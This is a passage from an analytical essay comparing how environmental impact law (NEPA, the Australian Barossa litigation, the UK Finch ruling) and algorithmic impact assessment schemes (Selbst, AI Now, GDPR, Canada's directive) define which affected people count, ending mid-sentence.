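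The islanders no longer had a simple way to challenge the approval, so they relied instead on a rule that a company must revise its plan if a significant new environmental risk arises that the plan doesn't provide for. The "environment" includes the cultural features of a place. The islanders argued that the pipeline would disturb Ampiji, a rainbow serpent who looks after the sea, and the travels of an ancestral being called the Crocodile Man. They also argued that it could damage ancient objects on land now under the sea.

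In the Federal Court of Australia's *Munkara v Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2024), Justice Natalie Charlesworth heard 23 Indigenous witnesses and ten experts and ruled against them on every point:

- The islanders had based their case on the beliefs of three clans as peoples, so they had to show that the clans broadly shared them. Witnesses disagreed about the stories and about whether they extended to the pipeline's route.
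- One account placed Ampiji in a freshwater lake that the sea had covered. It came from a "cultural mapping" exercise that a geoscientist had carried out with some islanders. Charlesworth found that parts of the exercise lacked integrity, and she lost confidence in all of it.
- The chance that the route held archaeological objects was negligible.
- A risk is "new" only if it comes from facts that arose after the regulator accepted the plan, and these risks did not.

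The objectors who lived 138 kilometres from the drilling won and those whose islands were 7 kilometres from the pipeline lost because the two groups had to prove different things. Tipakalippa needed to show only that he had an interest that the work might affect, and most of the evidence for that was in Santos' own documents. The three islanders had to prove that a particular harm was new, and sufficiently likely and serious. People can have a good claim to be consulted even if they cannot prove in advance what they would say about the harm, and consultation is partly meant to find that out.

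The disagreement among witnesses also shows that if a company consults a group by meeting only one set of elders, it may hear only one version of a shared belief, and a court may later find that version unrepresentative.

Santos resumed work on the pipeline. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder group critical of the company, estimated in *Federal Court ruling on Barossa pipeline gets Santos out of hot water* that the project had lost 16 months and that regulatory delays could have cost $800 million. The field began producing gas in September 2025.

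### Matching the boundary to the findings

In the five disputes that objectors won, the courts had different laws to apply but mostly objected to similar mistakes:

| Project | Boundary | Who or what fell outside | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dakota Access | Half a mile around the crossing | A reservation 0.55 miles downstream | Sent back; easement cancelled in 2020 | Kept running; new easement in 2026 |
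| Trans Mountain | Pipeline and terminal only | Tankers, and the people along their route | Cancelled and sent back | Approved again in 2019; opened in 2024 |
| Union Hill compressor station | Population taken from a database | Residents the estimate missed | Cancelled and sent back | Developers dropped the pipeline in 2020 |
| Brownsville terminals | Two miles for communities, 31 for air | Communities in more than 360 block groups | Sent back in 2021; cancelled in 2024; cancellation withdrawn in 2025 | Approved again in 2023 and 2025 |
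| Barossa drilling | Legal interests only | Clans with ties to the sea | Acceptance set aside | New plan accepted in 2023; gas in 2025 |

These courts required the boundary for people to fit the findings about effects, and none of them set a distance. An assessor who predicts that pollution will travel 31 miles, or that a spill could damage fishing grounds, has to consider the people in those places or explain why not. Unlike a radius, this rule could also work for software.

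Judges can also enforce this rule without being experts. They usually defer to an agency on how far pollution travels, but they can see when it gives one answer in its chapter on air and another in its chapter on communities. In most of these cases, the objectors' best evidence came from the agency's or the developer's own papers.

The rule's main weakness is that an agency could learn to avoid trouble by looking for fewer effects. FERC lost in 2021 because it had modelled air pollution out to 31 miles but looked for affected residents only within two. If it had modelled only two miles, the boundaries would have matched, and residents would have needed their own evidence that the pollution went further. Standing Rock and Union Hill suggest a partial remedy, because in both cases the court took account of outside information, including comments from another agency and a survey by residents.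 But this works only if outsiders see a draft in time and somebody has the skill to respond to it.

The rule did little to stop projects. Of the five, only the pipeline through Union Hill was abandoned. The objectors got fuller studies, some new conditions and, in Australia, a real consultation, while the companies faced delays, some of them very expensive. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County* in May 2025, US judges have had to defer more to agencies on where a study stops. FERC cited that ruling when it approved Rio Grande for the third time.

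## Impact assessment carried over to algorithms, 2017 to 2023

*Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst, 2017) proposed that police departments write impact statements for software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Departments had begun to buy such software, but Selbst, a legal scholar, argued that they knew little about how well it worked or whether it was unfair to minorities, and had little reason to find out. He compared their ignorance to that of regulators in the early 1970s, who lacked basic information about environmental damage.

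### Impact statements for police software

Selbst thought lawsuits over discrimination would not solve the problem. Courts look for a decision-maker to blame and ask whether an equally effective but fairer method existed, and with predictive software there may be no way to tell. One of his examples was a list of people whom Chicago's police considered likely to be involved in a shooting. If the list had 400 names and 95 percent belonged to Black men, in a city that was 33 percent Black, the gap might come from biased records, the software's design or real differences in crime. No reliable independent figure exists that would separate these causes. At Logan airport, the FAA and Boston had census figures to compare with, though they argued about which one to use.

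He therefore wanted to require the information first. His "algorithmic impact statement" followed the environmental one closely:

- The department compares several systems, and the option of buying none, by measuring how accurate each one is and how it affects different groups.
- It publishes a draft that names the option it prefers and lists ways to reduce the harm, such as offering social services to people on a list instead of watching them more closely.
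- The public comments twice, first on the scope and then on the draft, and the department has to respond to opposing views in the final statement.
- Courts can set aside a decision that rests on an inadequate study.

Selbst also wanted judges to do more than they can under NEPA. Since *Robertson*, a US agency can describe a harm and go ahead anyway. A law on algorithms could require judges to check whether the police had given discrimination enough weight. But he warned that a judge who went too far would be choosing a definition of fairness on behalf of the department and the public.

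Selbst's proposal had no method for finding affected people. It covered the groups that discrimination law protects, although he noted that heavy policing might damage poor neighbourhoods just as much. To identify anyone else, he relied on people to come forward. Residents of the same street can disagree about extra patrols, which may lead to more arrests but which some of them may have asked for. He thought people were more likely to settle such disagreements locally than under a rule from above.

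### Affected communities in AI Now's framework

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group, extended the idea to all public agencies. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed that each agency publish its definition of an automated decision system and list the systems it had or planned to get. It would assess how each system might affect different communities and take comments before committing itself. Outsiders could then challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court. The agency would renew the assessment regularly, for example every two years, and give independent researchers access to the system once it was running.

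This framework gave affected people a larger role than Selbst's did. The agency would talk to them before the formal comment period and explain why the system would benefit them on balance, and they could suggest researchers they trusted. Part of the reasoning came from environmental impact assessment. In Corpus Christi, Texas, assessors of a highway project had not anticipated that it would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents won a settlement worth millions of dollars. Reisman and colleagues warned that assessors often describe effects on the dominant culture and overlook or misread effects on marginalised people.

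They also wanted agencies to count harms of representation, as when Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. That label insulted even people who had never used the software and whose pictures it had never processed.

Two boundary problems remained. The first was which systems to assess. Reisman and colleagues wanted to exclude spell-checkers but include software that assigns pupils to schools. They also wanted to cover systems that agencies obtain without a purchase, because Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. The second was which people to approach. The framework does not define "affected communities", so the agency would choose them itself, before the comment period in which anyone left out could object.

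### Whose views European data protection law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply a month later. Under Article 35(9), an organisation writing a data protection impact assessment must, "where appropriate", seek the views of data subjects or their representatives on what it intends to do. It does not have to compromise commercial or public interests, or security, to do so.

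A data subject is a living person whom the data identify or could identify. An organisation can find these people easily because they are in its own records. Santos had a similar reason for wanting to consult only licence holders. But Article 35(9) leaves out anyone whose data the organisation does not process, however badly the system affects them. An employer that scores job applicants might ask the applicants for their views, but the article gives it no reason to ask the families who depend on their wages.

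Reisman and colleagues noticed a related gap in the GDPR's definition of profiling, which concerns individuals. Some police software forecasts crime by place, so it may affect everyone who lives there without profiling any of them.

The rule covers people whose personal data trained a system, since they are data subjects even if the system never scores them. However, an organisation must write an assessment if there is a high risk to "natural persons", which means any human being, but it only has to consider consulting data subjects. A risk to bystanders could therefore require an assessment in which nobody consults them.

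The Aarhus Convention also uses the phrase "where appropriate" when it encourages developers to identify the people concerned, but unlike Article 35, it requires notice and gives people a right to comment. Reisman and colleagues objected that organisations do not share Article 35 assessments with the public or involve outside researchers in them.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada required federal departments to carry out algorithmic impact assessments under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. The directive covers any system that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a "client". An administrative decision affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, so the client is the person the decision is about. Amendments in 2023 extended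 the directive to internal services such as hiring and the security screening of employees, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

Before launch, the department fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, from little to very high. Duties increase with the level. Under the 2023 text, a Level I system needs no outside review. Level II needs at least one expert reviewer. Levels III and IV need two, and a human must make the final decision. The reviewers can be academics, government scientists or a contractor. Clients have a right to an explanation and to information about how to challenge a decision, but the department does not have to ask them or the public for their views on the system.

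The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, has 106 questions, up from 85 in an earlier version that was in use in 2024. They carry these points:

| What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Project, system, algorithm and decision | 29 | 62 |
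| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** |

The level depends on the risk total as a percentage of 169. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk total.

Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53 percent, which makes it Level III. The discount lowers the score to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system drops to Level II. The department needs 62 mitigation points to get the discount, and it can earn 67 without consulting anyone. Under the 2023 text, it could then let the software decide without a human. A department that does consult may still not hear from clients, because the guidance lists federal colleagues among the people to consult, alongside clients and the groups that represent them.

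The instructions for missing information are a bigger weakness. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but it can understate the risk on risk questions. An official who has not found out whether a system will harm people with disabilities would record the lowest risk, which might lower the system's impact level. An environmental agency that looks for fewer effects at least has to publish a model that others can challenge.

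In November 2024 the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments log clients' complaints and unexpected impacts, and test whether a system might infringe human rights. The draft also replaced "affected individuals" with "clients" in the clause on explaining decisions. The government has since revised the directive, and the questionnaire is still compulsory in 2026. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to the directive before they adopt AI. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final results on a government website. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

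### When the measure drifts from the harm

A score like Canada's depends on somebody having decided what to count. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by Moss, Metcalf and colleagues, made this its main criticism of algorithmic impact assessment. They compared assessments in fields from the environment to privacy and found ten components in all of them:

1. a source of legitimacy, such as a law
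2. someone who must give an account, and a forum that receives it
3. an event that triggers the assessment
4. a time frame
5. public access to the results
6. public consultation
7. a method
8. assessors
9. the impacts they measure
10. the harms people suffer, and redress for them

None of the existing schemes for algorithms, they concluded, dealt adequately with all ten.

The report lists impacts and harms separately because it treats an impact as something assessors construct so that institutions can measure and act on it. In its example of a hiring algorithm, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly loses a job. If 400 qualified men and 200 qualified women apply and the software wrongly rejects 10 percent of each group, the measured impact is zero even though 60 people have been harmed.

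The uranium limits in Claiborne Parish had the same weakness, since they could not register the loss of a road.

The choice of measure also determines who is counted as affected. Moss, Metcalf and colleagues point out that a system can do harm both when it fails and when it works as its makers intended. A false match in a facial recognition search can lead to a wrongful arrest, which also affects the person's family. An accurate system can discourage people from joining a protest. An assessor who studies only error rates will count the person arrested, but probably not the family, and will not count the people who stayed away from the protest.

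Assessors can't fairly be blamed for using proxies, since nobody can study a harm at scale without measuring something. The report accepts this and recommends keeping the measure as close to the harm as possible and letting a wide range of people help design the process. But this is circular, because assessors need to know who is affected before they can choose a good measure, and the measure largely determines whom they find. Environmental scoping avoids this problem at least partly, because people the agency had not thought of can come forward.

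### Companies assessing themselves

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst turned from the police to private companies. He thought impact assessments were most useful when a project's effects are hard to measure, its builders have the expertise but not the incentive to study them, and the public cannot find out about them any other way. AI met all three conditions, but they also meant that companies would have to assess their own systems.

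Selbst separated two goals of impact assessment. The first is to make developers think about harm early, while changes are still easy to make. He expected this to work only in organisations that feel a social obligation, because a company that merely wants to comply will be guided by profit and the fear of lawsuits. The second is to record what developers decided and why, so that lawmakers and the public can learn from it. This record can be valuable whatever the company's motives. Hiring an independent assessor might not help much, since assessors depend on the industry for their income.

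If he is right, a company that only wants to comply will probably define the affected population as narrowly as the law allows, though its assessment will at least document that choice. Objectors in the environmental cases, such as those at Brownsville, made good use of such documents, which were public. Outsiders can't do the same with an assessment that a company keeps private.

Selbst also saw reasons to skip this step. Reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, and some technologies, such as facial recognition, may need stricter rules immediately. Requiring assessments also does not guarantee that they are done. In a draft of the article, Selbst noted doubts about how often Canadian departments completed required assessments, and cited a newspaper report in which the privacy commissioner said that the defence department had bypassed federal rules on AI.

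### Where the system itself ends

Rakova and Dobbe, in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023), applied ideas from environmental justice to algorithms. They started from the idea, in Metcalf, Moss and colleagues' *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), that impacts are "proxies" for harms, and asked who draws the boundary of the system and what power that gives them. If the system is only software and data, the affected people are those who use it or whom it scores. If it includes the computing infrastructure, they also include people who breathe the air and drink the water near a data centre. Rakova and Dobbe noted that researchers had paid much more attention to AI's carbon emissions than to water pollution from cloud companies' operations.

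They recommended opening audits to a wider range of evidence and people, giving those harmed a real means of redress, and studying impacts in particular places and relationships. They cite a survey of 189 people involved in algorithmic audits that helps explain why. Most auditors relied on quantitative tools, and their main difficulties were lack of support for audits and lack of power to enforce the results.

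They also describe research on forest management in Nepal, where people's relation to the forest, and therefore their knowledge of it, depended on their gender, literacy and caste. As with the Tiwi Islanders, one representative may not be enough for such a community.

The wider boundary is an improvement for data centres, where distance still matters and environmental methods need little adaptation. It is harder to use for the rest of an AI system. Rakova and Dobbe give auditors questions to explore but no rule for when to stop. Almost everyone has some connection to a large language model's social and ecological surroundings, so an assessor with a deadline needs a reason to leave some people out.

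### What the early schemes left behind

These are the main features that let outsiders influence an environmental study in the United States, with the "interested persons" of the 1978 scoping rule, and what became of them:

| | NEPA under the 1978 rules | Selbst's proposal | AI Now's proposal | GDPR assessment | Canada's directive (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scoping | Yes | Yes | Partly: early talks with communities | No | No |
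| Public comment on a draft | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the agency commits itself | No; views of data subjects "where appropriate" | No; expert review from Level II |
| Duty to reply | Yes | Yes | Agencies should answer outstanding questions | No | No |
| Public record | Draft and final statements | Draft and final statements | Yes, plus access for researchers | No duty to publish | Final results only |
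| Court review of the assessment | Yes, of procedure | Yes, of procedure and partly of substance | Yes, or by an oversight body | No specific route for the public | None in the directive; clients can challenge decisions |

The scholars who carried impact assessment over to algorithms kept almost all of it, while the governments dropped most of the stages at which outsiders can speak. Canada usefully kept publication, but it publishes the final questionnaire, which is too late for anyone to add a missing group. Rakova and Dobbe also cite research on European registers of algorithms, which found that an entry gives too little social and political context to show a system's real effects.

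Canada's directive and the guidance on its tool do not explain why departments need not take public comment. The usual objections to a full procedure are cost, delay and the exposure of trade secrets, and the two proposals had included responses to them.

Cost is the most serious objection for small organisations. Critics have long complained that NEPA studies are too long and expensive, and many US police departments have ten officers or fewer. Selbst replied that some expense is useful if it makes a department ask whether it needs the software. States could share the work, and a department could avoid the full statement if a cheap standard test found no significant disparity. However, the test could only detect disparities affecting the groups it was designed to include. Reisman and colleagues worried that researchers and communities might end up testing government systems without pay.

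The argument about speed has some merit. A department may update its software many times in the life of one highway, and a full assessment for each update could delay a correction. But an assessment that is never updated goes out of date. The AI schemes improved on NEPA in this respect. Critics had complained that NEPA did not require agencies to check whether their predictions came true, whereas AI Now proposed renewing assessments regularly and Canada requires scheduled reviews.

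Trade secrets are the weakest of the three reasons. Selbst pointed out that an auditor can compare a program's inputs and outputs without seeing its code. Reisman and colleagues doubted that a system's existence, its purpose or the results of an assessment could be trade secrets, and wanted agencies to make vendors waive secrecy over test results. An agency can tell people whom a system will score, and ask who else it might affect, without revealing how it calculates the score.

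Scoping would be the easiest feature to restore, because it comes before any drafting or model testing. Canada could require it only for Levels III and IV, as it already limits other duties by level. It would first have to stop giving unknown risks the lowest score, or the systems that departments understand least could be exempted from scoping.

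## Which downstream and combined effects count, 2017 to 2026

Rakova and Dobbe gave auditors no rule for when to stop following an AI system's effects. US environmental law has had several such rules, which judges, Congress and the White House rewrote repeatedly between 2017 and 2026. Most of the disputes were about pollution from somebody else's activity. For example, a power station may burn gas from a new pipeline and pollute the air of people who live far from the pipeline.

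### What an agency can refuse

The rule courts were applying in 2017 came from a case about Mexican lorries. In 2001 President George W. Bush planned to lift a 1982 ban on most Mexican lorries travelling beyond the border area. Congress wanted the Transportation Department to write safety rules first. The department's environmental assessment covered the small effects of the rules, such as extra roadside inspections, but not the exhaust from the lorries that would come once the ban was lifted.

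In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously accepted this. The department had to register any Mexican carrier that met the safety rules, so it could not have acted on a finding about exhaust. Justice Clarence Thomas concluded that an agency with no power to prevent an effect is not its legally relevant cause. That makes sense if the study exists only to inform the department's decision. But NEPA doesn't apply to the president, who could have kept the lorries out, so nobody had to study the air in the towns they would drive through.

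FERC has more power over gas pipelines, because it can refuse one whose harm to the public outweighs its benefits. That power mattered in *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2017), which concerned three linked pipelines through Alabama, Georgia and Florida, the longest called Sabal Trail. Power stations in Florida would burn most of the gas, but FERC had not estimated how much carbon dioxide they would emit.

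The D.C. Circuit held that FERC had to estimate the emissions or explain why it couldn't. Burning the gas was the project's purpose, so the emissions were easy to foresee, and FERC could have refused the pipelines because of them. Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented on this point, arguing that only a Florida state board could license the power stations, so FERC was not the legal cause of their emissions. FERC published an estimate and approved the pipelines again in 2018.

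The same judges accepted FERC's analysis of poor and minority communities along the route. So the ruling added carbon dioxide emissions to the study, but not the people living around the power stations.

### Combined effects deleted, restored and deleted again

Suppose a neighbourhood's air contains 8.2 units of fine particles and the legal limit is 9. Three gas projects nearby would each add 0.3. A study of any one of them would report 8.5, which is within the limit, but all three together would raise the level to 9.1. The 1978 definition of cumulative impact required agencies to add up such effects, including those of projects that another company might foreseeably build.

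That duty was in regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality. NEPA itself has never contained the word "cumulative", so each new administration could change the rule without Congress:

| Date | What changed | Consequence for combined effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The council rewrote its rules under President Trump | It deleted the definition, and told agencies generally to leave out effects that were remote in time or place or that they could not prevent |
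| 2022 | The council revised them under President Biden | Agencies again had to study direct, indirect and cumulative effects |
| 2023 | Congress amended NEPA | Studies must cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects of the proposed agency action, with limits on length and time |
| 2024 | The council added environmental justice to its rules | Effects explicitly included disproportionate harm to communities with environmental justice concerns |
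| January 2025 | Trump revoked Executive Order 12898, and a separate 1977 order on which the council's rules rested | Agencies lost the presidential instruction to look for unequal harm |
| February 2025 | The council announced that it was withdrawing all its NEPA rules | Each agency follows its own procedures |

Lazarus (2025) reports in *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* that the Interior Department went further and turned most of its own regulations into guidelines outside the official code. Residents will probably find it harder to hold the department to procedures set out in guidelines.

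Without the regulations, *Kleppe*, the 1976 coal case, is again the main authority on combined effects, so an agency may have to add up the effects of the three gas projects only if all of them are pending before it at the same time.

### The people at the other end of the railway

In December 2021 the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, approved 88 miles of track in Utah. The line would connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network, and trains would carry crude to refineries in Texas, Louisiana and elsewhere. Howe reports in *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review* that the line would quadruple production at Utah's largest oil and gas fields.

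The board held six public meetings for its study and received more than 1,900 comments. The impact statement ran to more than 600 pages, or more than 3,600 with its appendices and replies. It covered noise, water and wildlife along the new line, estimated how many oil wells the railway would lead to, and considered the greenhouse gases from refining.

Environmental groups and Eagle County, Colorado, still found gaps in the board's review, and in *Eagle County, Colorado v. Surface Transportation Board* (2023) the D.C. Circuit agreed about many of them. One was that the board had not quantified the effects of refining on environmental justice communities on the Gulf Coast, according to the passage quoted in Railway Age's *Court Halts Uinta Basin Railway Project*. Much as in the Sabal Trail case, the judges reasoned that the harm was foreseeable and that the board could consider it when deciding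 whether to approve the line. They cancelled the approval.

The Supreme Court reversed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). All eight participating justices agreed on the result, and four joined Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion. By Lazarus's count, the Court has decided eighteen NEPA cases, including this one, and environmental plaintiffs have lost all of them.

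NEPA requires a study of the "proposed action", which here was a railway. Other companies would drill for the oil and refine it. Kavanaugh's main argument was that a separate project breaks the chain of legal causation even if it is foreseeable, so an agency does not have to analyse the effects of projects it has no authority to regulate.

He also required courts to defer to the agency's practical judgement about how far to follow indirect effects, if that judgement falls within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even if a study is flawed, a court need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to think a better study might have changed the agency's decision.

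Both points reflected Kavanaugh's complaint about delay. He thought project opponents had turned NEPA into a way to stop or slow construction, and that agencies afraid of lawsuits wrote ever longer impact statements. He repeated Rehnquist's view from the Three Mile Island case that policy disagreements belong in the political process.

The ruling protects the refineries' neighbours more if it rests on deference than if it rests on the projects being separate. Under deference, an agency has to make a reasonable choice about the neighbours, and a court can ask for its reason. An agency that can treat the projects as separate can leave the neighbours out without considering them. Lazarus finds the opinion vague on which argument it relies on, though closer in its wording to deference. The companies had asked for a categorical exclusion of upstream and downstream effects. The government supported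 the companies but argued against a categorical exclusion.

The older rulings on boundaries conflict less with *Seven County* than they may seem to. At Brownsville, FERC had studied only people within two miles of terminals whose pollution could travel 31 miles. Because that pollution came from the project itself, the argument about separate projects doesn't excuse the mismatch. Courts' deference to agencies might, but an agency would still have trouble defending a two-mile limit as reasonable without explaining why it chose it.

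Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025), a commentary by environmental law scholars, argues that the majority misread causation. In tort law, a landlord who refuses to fix a tenant's lock may be liable for a burglary, even though the burglar made his own decision to break in. NEPA only requires an agency to examine effects, not to pay damages, so it is odd that the agency should have to look less far ahead than the landlord.

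The same commentary finds a problem with the majority's exception for projects closely connected in time and place. Kavanaugh's example was homes built at the same time as a neighboring ski resort, as in the Methow Valley. But those homes would have been on private land, which the Forest Service did not control. If they count, the line does not depend only on who regulates what, and agencies and courts will have to keep arguing about which projects are really a single project.

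### Justice Sotomayor's narrower ground

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result by relying on *Public Citizen*. Railway law did not allow the board to refuse a line because of what other companies would do with its cargo. Since the board could not act on harm from drilling or refining, it did not have to study that harm further. She criticised the majority for relying on policy. Reason's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* quotes her view that the result followed "inexorably" from precedent.

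The two opinions reach the same result in the Utah case, but they probably wouldn't for the Florida pipelines. FERC can refuse a pipeline on environmental grounds, so under Sotomayor's test it would still have to estimate the power stations' emissions. Under Kavanaugh's test it probably wouldn't have to, because the power stations are separate projects that the state licenses, much as Judge Brown argued in 2017.

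Her test usefully ties the study to a decision that somebody can make, but it still makes the treatment of affected people depend on something unrelated to how badly they are affected. Whether a family beside a refinery counts depends on whether the regulator of the project bringing in the oil can weigh refinery pollution.

The remaining protection for people who live near the refinery is mostly its air permit, which limits what it may emit. NEPA does not apply to decisions under the Clean Air Act. A refinery that handles more oil within its existing limits would generally need no new study of who lives nearby.

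The ruling did not end the dispute over the railway, because the D.C. Circuit had also found errors under endangered species law and in the board's weighing of railway policy. In October 2025 that court sent the case back without cancelling the approval, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

### One thousand feet out of 157 miles

The D.C. Circuit applied *Seven County* to a gas pipeline in August 2025. The Saguaro pipeline would run about 157 miles from a gas hub in West Texas to the Rio Grande, cross the border and connect with a Mexican pipeline to an export terminal. FERC took responsibility for only the 1,000 feet at the border, about 0.1 percent of the length in Texas. Its short environmental assessment of that stretch found minimal effects.

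The Sierra Club and Public Citizen, the group from the lorry case, wanted FERC to study the rest. After *Seven County*, they conceded that their argument about indirect effects could no longer succeed. In *Sierra Club and Public Citizen v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), Judge Justin Walker rejected all their other arguments and held that FERC could limit its study to the border section because it had reasonably declined to regulate the rest.

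In earlier decisions going back three decades, FERC had limited itself to border sections of between 703 and 1,400 feet and left the rest to state regulators, so it did not invent this rule to avoid one study. Texas regulators also oversee the longer section, although Texas has no general equivalent of NEPA.

But this goes further than *Public Citizen*, where the Transportation Department had no power to keep Mexican lorries out. Walker accepted that FERC did have the power to regulate all 157 miles. An agency can now reduce the number of people it must study by choosing not to use its authority. The court will review that choice, but as a question about regulating gas, in which the residents along the route hardly matter.

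The opponents also feared that the company would call the pipeline purely Texan to avoid federal review and later use it for gas from other states. Walker replied that nobody could know, and that FERC could return to the matter if it happened. By then the pipeline would already be built. The opponents could at least compare the company's later use of the pipeline with its written statement about the first use.

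### FERC stops adding and proposes to stop modelling

An article for ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, pointed out that the ruling's reasoning on deference seemed to apply to cumulative effects as well as indirect ones. FERC went further in June 2026, when it concluded in an order approving a gas project in Ohio and Pennsylvania that NEPA requires it to study the effects of the project under review but not those of separate projects. *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* (Anchondo and Farah, 2026) reports that FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the cumulative analysis a waste of time and money for staff and applicants.

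In the example above, FERC could now report 0.3 units for each of the three projects without mentioning 9.1. Existing pollution may still appear as background. The other two projects would not appear until they were running, when they would become background for a fourth project.

Four months later FERC proposed to give up a second tool, air dispersion models, which predict where pollution from a chimney will go and how concentrated it will be there. Under a draft policy issued in October 2026 by four votes to one, FERC would no longer require these models for compressor stations and gas export terminals, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Proposes Dropping Air Modeling for Compressor Stations, LNG* (2026). It would also stop relying on them in its own reviews. FERC took comments on the draft until 16 November.

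The majority argues that the federal and state air agencies already require such models and understand them better. Commissioner Judy Chang, who voted against the draft, replied that the agencies and FERC use the models for different purposes, which would weaken that argument. State programmes aim to keep a whole air region, which can be as large as a state, within the limits, whereas FERC looks at how badly a project affects the air nearby, usually within 50 kilometres. *Submit Comment to FERC on Air Dispersion Policy*, a comment form that opponents of the draft put online, quotes this part of her dissent.

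The same form quotes Swett calling the models a source of "confusion, delay and litigation risk". She is right about the litigation, since FERC's own air data helped the residents' case at Brownsville. If FERC drops the models, residents can no longer learn from its documents that pollution will spread beyond the area where it studied the people affected. They would have to get the evidence from a state permit file or pay for a model themselves.

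Kavanaugh thought NEPA had led to fewer AI data centres, among other projects. But most data centres need no federal study, because a company that builds on its own land with its own money triggers NEPA only if it needs something like a federal permit to fill a wetland. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the energy projects that serve them. The order promotes categorical exclusions, under which agencies don't identify an affected population, and presumes that a federal contribution of less than half the cost does not trigger NEPA. When an agency does study a data centre that needs a wetland permit, it may now consider only the effects of filling the wetland and leave out households downwind of the gas turbines that power the site. If a new compressor station supplies the turbines, FERC's 2026 changes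 would let it study the station without adding the turbines' pollution or modelling where the station's own pollution goes. People living between the station and the turbines may still count in a state's review of each air permit, but no federal study would have to add up their exposure to pollution from both.

### Long studies and missing people

The complaint about length is well founded. Impact statements averaged more than 600 pages and took four to five years, according to White House figures that Lazarus cites. In 2023 Congress set a general limit of 150 pages and two years. The Utah railway received approval in December 2021, but construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled three and a half years later. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcome the decision as ending an era in which lower courts had transformed the act.

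A very long study doesn't serve the people it covers particularly well either, because few residents can read 3,600 pages in a comment period. A short chapter on who will breathe which pollutants would probably help them more.

However, counting people is probably not why studies are long. The wider radius at Brownsville added 41 pages to the environmental justice analysis for Rio Grande. That is a lot within a 150-page limit, but the limit excludes appendices, where tables of population figures can go. Another 41 pages would have lengthened the Utah statement and its supporting papers by about 1 percent.

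Kavanaugh's better argument is that there is always another group to add. If the board had studied the refineries' neighbours, someone could have asked about people who live near the petrol stations. Fixing an omission costs little compared with a lawsuit over it, and an agency that cannot predict which omission will lead a court to overturn its approval has reason to study everything. A firm stopping point, which the 2017 rule had not provided, removes that fear.

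The effects on the Gulf Coast were also hard to estimate, because refineries there would process other crude if the Utah oil never came. The railway would therefore cause much less extra pollution than refining its oil produces. An estimate might have been small or very uncertain, which would have been a reason to write a short section explaining the uncertainty. The D.C. Circuit's approach allowed this.

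Lazarus objects that the majority cited no evidence that NEPA had led to fewer railways, homes or jobs. He argues that officials who learn of a harm often reduce it voluntarily, by choosing a less damaging alternative or adding conditions, and that they might never have looked without the act. If so, a narrower study could leave in place harms that officials would otherwise have reduced. FERC, for example, still approved the Brownsville terminals, but it added air quality measures near them after its second analysis.

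The ruling seems right that assessors must be able to stop tracing effects somewhere, but wrong about where. It draws the line at the limits of the regulator's authority, which are easy to identify but reflect how government is organised rather than how harm spreads. Sotomayor's test would have decided the railway case the same way, but would have kept power stations in the study of a pipeline built to supply them. Legislators may narrow reviews further. Farber (2026) notes in *What's Left of NEPA?* that advocates of faster permits still treat weakening the act as a priority, even though it has lost much of its force over three years.

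### Oil from Horse Hill

Eleven months before *Seven County*, the UK Supreme Court reached almost the opposite conclusion. Surrey County Council had allowed a company to expand an oil site at Horse Hill, south of London, and produce oil from six wells over 25 years. The environmental statement estimated the site's own greenhouse gas emissions at about 140,000 tonnes but left out the more than 10 million tonnes that burning the oil would release. Sarah Finch, who lived nearby, challenged the permission on behalf of a local campaign group.

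In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the court ruled for Finch by three votes to two. Both sides accepted that the oil, once extracted, would inevitably be refined and burned. Lord Leggatt held that the resulting emissions were therefore effects of the project. It made no difference that other companies would burn the oil elsewhere, or that the developer could not control them. He also held that the council could not ignore the emissions on the grounds that national climate policy would deal with them.

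Lord Sales dissented, arguing that a county council was the wrong body to judge emissions from fuel burned elsewhere and that the matter was one for national policy. His argument seems similar to Kavanaugh's.

The two laws differ in three ways that help to explain the results:

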